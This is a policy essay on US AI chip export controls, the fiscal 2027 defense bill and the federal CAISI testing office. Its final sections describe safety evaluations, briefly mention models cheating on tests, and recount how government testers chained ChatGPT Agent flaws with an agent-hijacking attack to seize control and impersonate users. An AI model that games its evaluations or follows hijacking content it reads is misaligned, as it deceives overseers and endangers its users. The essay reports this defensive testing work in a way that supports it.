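The next attempt started in the House, where the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 in January 2026 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by the committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* describes two performance thresholds. Chips above the lower one would need a licence, and selling chips above the higher one to China and other countries of concern would be illegal. Congress could also block a licence by passing a joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. But the president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress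 would usually need two-thirds of both chambers, and it has never stopped an arms sale this way.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill. He endorsed a social-media post that complained the bill would restrict the president and blamed it on "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff. Mast answered that he was building on Trump's own limits. Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted "present", objected that Congress would become a regulator and "is not a good regulator". Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, wanted a direct ban on H200 sales but accepted the bill without one.

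By July the sponsors had two companion measures, and the Senate's manager's amendment to the defense bill would contain all three, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. But the bill itself was in unusual trouble. It passed the House narrowly and largely along party lines, and MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes Senate Democrats blocking the start of debate because of military action against Iran and the level of spending. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate text that only the Armed Services Committee had passed. Congress has always eventually passed the NDAA, but no law requires it to.

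A scandal then changed the politics of the chip measures. Late in October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its directors. Huang has said he never believed she was a spy. House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Republicans had a further reason to act quickly, because Democrats had just won both chambers and would write the next bill.

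The White House shifted as well, without endorsing anything. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, it added language to the AI OVERWATCH Act against Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centers, and officials gave technical comments on another of the bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve the additions. The reporter Maggie Eastland, relying on people familiar with the talks, described the package as follows:

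- **AI OVERWATCH Act.** Nvidia and its competitors could not sell chips of the Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms.
- **Chip Security Act.** Commerce would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion.
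- **MATCH Act.** The United States would negotiate with key allies over chipmaking equipment, then apply its own controls to their companies. A late change lets firms such as the Dutch company ASML service restricted machines in China with US permission, where an earlier draft banned it.

Accounts of the Blackwell ban differ. In January Meeks expected it to last at least two years, while Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that permanently bans the most advanced chips. The difference can't be resolved until the text is published. As of 4 December 2026, negotiators expected to release it within days, and neither chamber had voted on a final bill. The chairs' approval makes enactment much more likely, but the GAIN AI Act had also looked fairly safe after the Senate passed it.

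If the package passes, it will be good evidence that security channels can produce binding rules with votes from both parties, even when a large company objects and the president is lukewarm. It will be weaker evidence that advocates can use those channels for safety, because the restrictions fall on companies that sell chips and chipmaking tools and on their foreign customers, and don't limit what American laboratories can train. The Chip Security Act comes closest to a safety measure, because it resembles the supply-chain monitoring that some effective altruists recommended after the 2024 election. An espionage scandal finally moved congressional leaders to act, and they could lose interest just as quickly.

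### The case for a clean bill

Opponents want Congress to pass a "clean" defense bill, with no export controls attached. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues for this in Townhall by citing a measure he voted for. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the defense act to classify commercial communications satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers then marketed satellites with no American parts, so that customers could avoid the US rules. The Defense and State departments came to think the restrictions were hurting American industry and security, but they could not relax them on their own because Congress had put them in a statute, and reform took nearly 15 years.

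Tiahrt expects the same from the chip measures, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Beijing's support for its chipmakers could have contributed as much to those sales as American controls did.

The comparison with the satellite rules is strongest on lock-in. Supporters want a statute precisely because a future president could not trade the controls away, but the satellite rules show the harm this can do if the controls turn out to be a mistake. An 18-month minimum would reduce that danger for one of the three acts. The circumstances are also similar, since in both cases members of Congress were legislating after a scandal about China.

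The comparison is much weaker on scope. The 1998 law covered satellites sold to any country, so a customer in Britain or Canada had the same reason to avoid American parts as one in a hostile state. The AI OVERWATCH Act is mainly about China and a few other countries. Congress loosened the satellite rules in section 1261 of the fiscal 2013 defense act, which fixed their global reach by letting the president take satellites off the munitions list. It kept a ban on sending them to China, the part of the old rules that most resembles the AI OVERWATCH Act. The crash in telecoms investment after 2000 also reduced demand for satellites, so it is hard to say how much of the American industry's decline was due to export rules.

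Tiahrt's precedent is a stronger argument against the other two acts. The Chip Security Act would require tracking for chips sold to friendly countries, and the Semiconductor Industry Association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened that objection at the end of November when it said it would require some foreign cloud customers to install software that can locate its processors. The MATCH Act would extend American controls to allied toolmakers, which would give them a reason to redesign their products without American components, as the satellite makers did.

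### The attempt to override state laws

The defense bill can also carry measures that safety advocates oppose. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill. The moratorium's supporters then turned to the NDAA. Trump and leading congressional Republicans wanted the fiscal 2026 act to override state AI laws, but MeriTalk reports that negotiators left the proposal out after strong resistance from both parties.

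Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws four days after the defense bill's text came out. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts against those laws in the following year as that order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement. None is a statute, and none used the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Congress took up the question in separate legislation instead, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

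Safety advocates had a lot to lose from the 2025 proposal, because a broad override could have cancelled a law California had enacted that September. The law required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, a more direct obligation than anything Congress had put on them in a defense act. The override could have taken up only a few lines of a 3,086-page bill that Congress negotiated in private and passed within days.

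## Did chip export controls serve AI safety?

The export controls on AI chips are the longest-running test so far of the leverage argument. They have been in force since October 2022, and politicians of both parties have supported them even though they cost American companies billions of dollars in sales. It is harder to say whether they made AI safer, partly because supporters have had at least three different benefits in mind.

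Some supporters of export controls want American laboratories to have a large enough lead over their Chinese rivals to stop for a few months, fix a dangerous model and still be first. Others want to use chips to monitor AI development. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, so a government that knows where the chips are knows roughly who could train such a model. Still others want to keep dangerous capabilities away from hostile users, such as an army planning cyberattacks.

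### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both tests. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but were otherwise much the same for AI work. It could legally sell them for about a year. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, to make it harder for Chinese factories to produce substitutes for the restricted chips.

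The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS replaced the test of connection speed with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's performance divided by its area. It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop resale through third countries, and added 13 organisations to the Entity List. BIS said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

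In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors, to its export controls. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the aims of that round as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry, which are much broader than limiting military modernization. In *International AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen of CSIS told Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, that some people found the military case for controlling memory more tenuous. Buchanan, who had not worked on that rule, answered that the memory had become vital to AI chips.

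The Biden administration's last big rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed largely shut out. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), officials would have judged exports by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the buyer accepted. The rule also created the first general export control on the weights of powerful unpublished models. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

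A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), was meant to help contract chip manufacturers find out whom they were really supplying. It followed reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had unwittingly made AI chips for Huawei. When it issued the rule, the bureau also added Sophgo, the Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip from TSMC, to the Entity List.

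The diffusion rule never took practical effect. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, though the factory rule stayed in place.

The government then went back and forth on individual chips. Commerce stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump, who reversed the decision in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China. By then Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that this remark angered Chinese officials, who told companies not to buy the H20. Nvidia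 sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, 15% of which would be $7.5 million.

Lawyers had questioned the 15% payment because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. When Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 in December 2025, his administration used the 25% import tariff instead. According to Mondaq, the tariff applies only to chips in two narrow bands of performance and memory speed, and the H200 falls within one of them. Case-by-case review followed in January 2026.

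The US approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China withheld approval for large imports. By November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips.

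The remote-access rule, which took effect two days later, dealt with rented chips. Until then, a Chinese company could often use a foreign data center to rent chips it could not legally buy. BIS had advised companies that providing computing capacity was a service its rules did not cover, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit applies to one data center, or to several that work together as one.

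The rule's limit of twelve million units is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their rated speed, 750 H200s would need nearly 11 years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their operator later starts serving restricted customers. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

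The same rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale's lawyers take this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing it.

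### How much computing power did China get anyway?

Nobody has a full count of the AI chips that Chinese companies use. The estimates cover different routes, and some of them conflict.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training the base model for R1, its January 2025 release, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Phenomenal World argues that either the controls worked, and R1 showed that innovation does not depend on American hardware, or they failed, and DeepSeek obtained banned chips. DeepSeek's account suggests a third possibility, that the company used a gap in the first rule. However, a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had also acquired restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore, so its account may be incomplete.

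Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain because smugglers hide their sales. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A month later the Financial Times, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, reported that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, that would be 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year at the same pace, which is reasonably consistent with the think tank's estimate.

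Renting could have supplied more computing power than smuggling. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the diffusion rule from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-center capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. A tenth of that capacity could run more than 200,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* relays TechCrunch reporting that Chinese laboratories also gained access abroad to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the company is barred from selling in China.

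The figures for Huawei differ most. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The shipment figures that Tiahrt cites against the chip bills put Huawei above that number in the first half of 2025 alone, and at nearly twice as many a year later. Some of the difference could come from what each source counts as an AI chip, since Huawei also sells weaker accelerators and its best chip combines two pieces of silicon. Stockpiles probably explain some of it too. Allen reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million pieces of silicon that ended up with Huawei, enough for about a million of its best chips. Huawei could therefore ship far more than Chinese factories produced, at least until the stock ran out. The growth in 2026 suggests that Kessler's figure was a poor guide to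 how much Huawei could supply.

The H200 numbers do not match either. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China for the quarter that ended in October 2026. At $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, while the 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may not count a chip as sold until the buyer takes delivery, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high. If the Hong Kong figure is roughly right, the H200s that Beijing kept out in 2026 outnumbered all the accelerators Huawei shipped in half a year, and Chinese policy mattered more than American policy for those chips.

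A 2025 survey by the research group Epoch AI found that about 75% of the total computing power of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China. The survey covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and relied largely on public reports, and Chinese owners had good reasons not to disclose their systems.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are closer together. Helen Toner told Wiblin in September 2025 that China was about nine months behind, possibly more. DeepSeek's R1 had come out three months after o1, OpenAI's comparable model, but she saw no Chinese equivalent of OpenAI's newer systems. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14, by comparing when American and Chinese models first reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks. The two estimates are compatible, because Toner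 was giving her impression of the current gap and Epoch AI was reporting an average. Neither estimate shows how much of the gap the controls caused.

### What a shortage of chips is worth in months

Suppose the computing power behind the best American model grows g-fold each year, and the best Chinese model always has 1/k as much. The Chinese developer reaches today's American level after t years, when g^t = k, so t = ln k / ln g. With a threefold deficit and fivefold growth, t is ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.68 years, or about eight months.

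| Deficit (k) | Lag if compute triples each year | Lag if compute grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 17 months |

A tenfold deficit in computing power causes a lag only about twice as long as a threefold deficit does, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the deficit. Rapid growth also shortens the lag from any given deficit. This is discouraging for people who hope that stricter controls will add years to the lag.

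If compute grows fivefold a year, the same formula implies that gaps of seven and nine months correspond to compute deficits of about 2.6-fold and 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's survey of supercomputers suggests a fivefold deficit, which should mean a gap of a full year. The mismatch may only reflect the roughness of the survey, but the formula also leaves out several factors that would make the real gap shorter.

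Better algorithms could shorten the eight-month lag. If they made training three times more efficient each year, and both countries got each improvement immediately, the lag would fall to about five months. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models, which saves some of the work of discovering what those models can do. And a country with a third of the total computing power can still put most of its share into one large training run.

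Other omissions have the opposite effect. A laboratory needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a shortage slows research and limits how many copies of a finished model can run. Two countries could have equally good models while only one has enough chips to use its model ten times as much as the other. The deficit is also unlikely to stay constant, since every new rule, smuggling route or Huawei factory changes it.

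### A lead to spend on caution

The same arithmetic limits how long an American pause could last. If American developers stopped increasing their training compute while Chinese developers kept increasing theirs, a threefold lead would be gone in about eight months.

That is still enough time to fix some problems. But the export rules do not require any American laboratory to slow down, and the officials behind them talked about keeping the lead. Buchanan recalled that Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, had called for "as large of a lead as possible" in a September 2022 speech. That goal sets no point at which the government would give up some of its lead for safety work.

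Buchanan did not think caution had to slow developers down. He told Allen that "you can go faster when you go safer" and gave the example of railways, where safety standards reduced accidents and let trains run faster. If he is right about AI, developers don't need a lead to be careful, and this reason for the controls is much weaker.

Competition among American companies also weakens the argument that chip controls help safety by preserving a lead over China. Several of these companies are ahead of China, so one that pauses alone will probably lose ground to an American rival before a Chinese one. Using the lead to slow down for safety would take a law or an agreement among the companies, and chip controls provide neither.

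The controls may even speed up American development. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were already waiting for its newest chips. If she is right, many of the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent will go to American laboratories. Someone who mainly fears losing control of a model inside one of those laboratories should see that as a drawback.

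Supporters can reasonably reply that even an unused lead is valuable because it gives the government and the companies the option to stop. If an American model did something alarming enough that they wanted to, they would have some months to do it. The evidence supports the claim that controls help preserve a lead, but not that anyone has used it for safety.

### Chips as a place to monitor AI

The controls have given officials more information about chips. Exporters must now keep records of who owns a foreign data center's customers. If a data center doesn't provide enough information, that counts as a warning sign the exporter must resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The remote-access rule exempts systems that recommend products or content to users, but companies must report to BIS when they rely on that exemption.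 Operators will therefore need some idea of what their customers are computing, which is a small step towards monitoring AI development itself.

Still, these records mostly identify customers. Officials can't learn from them what model a customer is training, how dangerous it might be or whether anyone has tested it. The records also don't cover large training runs inside the United States.

Enforcement has also been slow. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore-based Nvidia customer at the center of the Huang scandal, in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to it the next month. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still complaining that Commerce had restricted exports to Megaspeed too late. Trump suggested that Lutnick might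 have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Monitoring can also conflict with denial. If a Chinese laboratory moves from licensed American chips to Huawei's, American officials can no longer monitor it through the licence conditions. Someone who valued chips mainly for monitoring might therefore have preferred to sell the H200 under strict conditions, while someone who wanted denial would have refused to sell it. Beijing turned most of the H200s away, so the United States got little monitoring from the policy.

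The case for monitoring chips is mainly about the future. Governments might one day use records of chip ownership to verify an agreement on training limits, and a country that had never tracked chips would find it hard to start quickly. But by December 2026, no US rule connected those records to a safety requirement.

### Keeping capabilities from hostile users

The controls were meant to deny chips to China, and the evidence in their favour is strongest on that goal. Allen pointed out that Chinese procurement records showed the military using American chips to modernize nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. Toner thinks the controls have made it very difficult for Chinese companies to get enough computing power to match their American competitors. Such shortages probably slow military projects too.

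Chip export controls are better at limiting the largest training runs than at limiting military projects, which often need fewer chips than a frontier laboratory. An army that wants a few thousand chips for simulating weapons or analysing images can get them from smugglers, even if the controls make it very hard to assemble 100,000.

Export controls also lose much of their effect once someone publishes a capable model. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and other Chinese developers often do the same. A criminal group in Europe could then run the model on a modest number of chips without dealing with China. The controls can still delay when a given capability becomes freely available, by some fraction of the seven to nine months. That helps if hospitals, banks and software companies use the time to fix their weaknesses.

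Export controls also depend on which governments the US considers hostile. In 2025 the administration approved large data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. Toner worried that autocratic governments with close ties to China might gain control of an important source of power. She accepted that the projects might have few drawbacks if the facilities stayed fully under American control, but the details were not settled when she spoke. The diffusion rule would have limited such sales. The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for deals among approved companies.

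### Did safety advocates cause the controls?

Writers for Jacobin, a socialist magazine, have made the strongest claims about the advocates' influence. The magazine's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argues that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future and often worry about extinction from AI, were "key players" in the October 2022 decision.

CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded, had personal connections to the White House. Toner says CSET's analysis was influential. Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had both been senior fellows there before they joined the National Security Council. Buchanan names Chhabra and Chris McGuire among the people who thought through the policy. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022.

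Buchanan describes a group of officials who believed that computing power was central to AI and saw that the United States and its partners controlled the supply. Before entering government, he had made a similar argument in *Foreign Affairs*, disputing the common view that data mattered most. By his account, Sullivan and Biden were willing to hear the argument "from a bunch of tech folks" and act on it before ChatGPT made AI a popular topic.

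When Allen asked whether frontier AI had been on his mind in 2022, Buchanan said he had long been convinced of its importance for national security, but he would not speak for his colleagues. He thought the facts about Chinese military use were "kind of all you need". Allen observed that a rule has to state a reason that fits the law, and that officials may have other reasons they leave out. Their motives therefore cannot be determined from the official record. But believing that computing power matters is different from being concerned about AI safety, and nothing in Buchanan's account mentions accidents or loss of control as a reason for the October rule.

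Conventional security motives were strong enough to produce some controls. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* traces the restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment to Trump's first term, and Phenomenal World dates the wider policy change to 2017, when his administration's security strategy began to treat China's rise as a military threat. That administration cut Huawei off from many suppliers and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, also pushed for controls. A forum post on the Jacobin article, *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, lists him among the longtermists it blames. Calling him a longtermist stretches the term, because he also had ordinary commercial and strategic reasons to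 care about competition with China.

However, those motives had not led officials to target the chips that matter most. GPUs faced only minimal controls in 2021, but by October 2022 the government was restricting their export to all of China based on performance and connection speed. Someone had to explain why computing power mattered and where to set the limits, and people from CSET were well placed to do it.

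The United States would probably have tightened chip controls on China without any safety advocates, but later or in a different form. The analysts they funded probably influenced the design and timing. If so, advocates don't deserve most of the credit or blame for the controls, and the episode is weaker evidence of their leverage than it seems. They helped shape a policy that powerful people already wanted, but they did not get a safety requirement into it.

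### The goal nobody agreed on, and the arms race

Toner's main complaint is that there was "very little clarity and very little agreement" about what the controls were for. Officials' statements support her. In 2022 and 2023, officials spoke mostly about military modernization. By late 2024 the aims included delaying Chinese AI in general, and in 2025 Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to depend on American products.

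One reply is that a coalition does not need a single goal, since most laws serve several purposes. People who feared the Chinese military and people who feared the spread of powerful AI could both support a ban on selling H100s. If they had waited to agree on a purpose, there might have been no ban.

Supporting export controls without agreeing on their goal worked until the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be relatively weak at training models but good at running them once trained (inference). An official who only wanted to prevent the training of frontier models could allow its export, while one who worried about military use would want to block it. Lutnick, who wanted China to depend on American chips, had a reason to sell more. Without an agreed goal, Congress and the public had no standard for judging Trump's reversals, and Huang could win him over with a commercial argument.

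The other main objection is that the controls fed an arms race. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses effective altruist think tanks of promoting hostility to China by presenting AI development as a new arms race. The concern is that Beijing took the controls as a sign that the United States meant to hold China back, which gave it a reason to build its own chip industry and to see AI as a contest it had to win. American companies could then point to China's efforts as a reason not to slow down. According to Phenomenal World, the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

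Defenders answer that a country with fewer chips is less able to race. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* makes a similar argument, that slower spread means fewer dangerous actors. Defenders can also point out that China was trying to become self-sufficient well before the October 2022 controls. Huawei has grown since then, but nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without the controls.

In a different reply, Toner accepts that the two countries compete on AI but doubts that they are racing, because a race has a finish line and the winner takes all. AI might instead keep improving and spreading through the economy for decades. She also saw little sign in 2025 that Chinese leaders expected artificial general intelligence soon. If she is right, a government could restrict chips for ordinary security reasons without telling its own laboratories that they had to win at any cost. The objection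 would then apply more to how politicians and companies talked about the controls than to the controls themselves.

That reply would be more convincing if officials had kept the rules separate from the rhetoric, but they regularly defended the rules as a way to win. China's refusal to accept most of the H200s also gives the objection some support. Beijing could have bought much better chips than it could make in quantity, but it preferred to protect its own industry. By late 2026, loosening the controls could no longer restore China's old dependence on American chips, so advocates who had hoped to trade chips for safety commitments had less to offer than they would have had in 2022.

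## What has government testing of AI models achieved?

Counting chips doesn't show export officials whether the models trained on them are dangerous. That requires testing the models, which in the US government has mainly been the job of one small office in the Commerce Department, now called CAISI. The office has no power over the companies whose models it tests, but its work bears much more directly on AI safety than a chip licence does.

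### How the institute survived a change of president

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST around the time of its October 2023 executive order. Some of the institute's leaders came from the AI safety field, including Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher whom the Commerce Secretary named head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By December, it and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had tested OpenAI's o1 before release.

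The institute was in a weak position when Trump returned to office, because he revoked the 2023 order and no statute protected the institute. It had no part in an AI summit in Paris early in 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), but a draft press release seen by one of Axios' sources left it with largely the same responsibilities. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI, removing "safety" from its name.

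Lutnick's department presented this as a break with the past. According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained in its announcement that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet in the same announcement, it gave the center national-security tasks, such as looking for back doors in adversaries' AI systems and working with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies on tests.

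The security mandate probably helped the center survive by giving the new administration its own reason to keep work that Biden had started. Support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public also helped, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had reason to present the outcome as a success, but companies did have an interest in keeping a single Washington office that understood their models.

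A security mandate also gave officials grounds for moving the work elsewhere, so it protected the testing better than the office that did it. In mid-2025, according to Horizon, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies could test whether AI could help with weapons of mass destruction.

Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The office then took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

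### What an evaluation involves

A pre-deployment evaluation starts with a voluntary agreement that lets the center examine a developer's major new models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A released model will usually refuse to help with a weapon, and testers can't tell from the refusal whether it is able to help. They need to know because users may find a way around the safeguards, and anyone who stole the weights could remove them.

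In a typical cyber test, evaluators ask the model to break into a computer system built for the test and record how far it gets. In biological tests, they usually ask for help a person would need in a laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. They then compare the results with those of earlier models or human experts. Evaluators test safeguards separately by trying to get a protected model to give answers it should refuse.

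Some of these questions are secret. An evaluator can't judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct without knowing how such weapons work. The agreements therefore allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the center convenes.

The developer receives the findings and decides what to do about them. It can release the model without the center's approval. The public often learns nothing, because the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

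Testing has become harder as companies sell agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way, so evaluators have to examine every step. Models can also cheat on tests, a problem the center has covered on its research blog. If testers find no dangerous capability in a few weeks, that is fairly weak evidence that the model lacks one, since users will have much longer to look.

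### More than 40 evaluations

By 5 May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements, which is a lot for such a small office, although NIST did not break the total down by depth or subject.

On the same day, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta, which was also building frontier models, was not among the five.

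The center has published only some of its results. The reports on American models include the joint test of o1 and an earlier one of an upgraded Claude model from Anthropic. In 2026 it published assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. UK AISI and the center also jointly tested the cyber skills of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models.

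Chinese models are easier to report on. Companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their weights, so the center can download and test a model without making any promises to its developer. The results help officials judge how far behind China is and whether American companies should use the models. But the developer doesn't have to respond, and once people have copied the weights, no one can recall them.

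According to NIST, the center has agreed to support evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. These evaluations could eventually matter to companies that want federal customers. The center has also written guidance on the statistics of model testing and on monitoring models after release.

### Findings that changed a safeguard

The most detailed public case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and visit websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in the product. A skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the systems the agent could reach in a session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

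OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other defenses, according to CyberScoop. The researchers then combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking an agent by corrupting the material it works from. According to a summary of the company's post in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the combined attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI already employed outside testers, who might have found the same attack later. Still, the company's own staff had seen the problem and dismissed it, which is a good argument for having people outside the company test its products.

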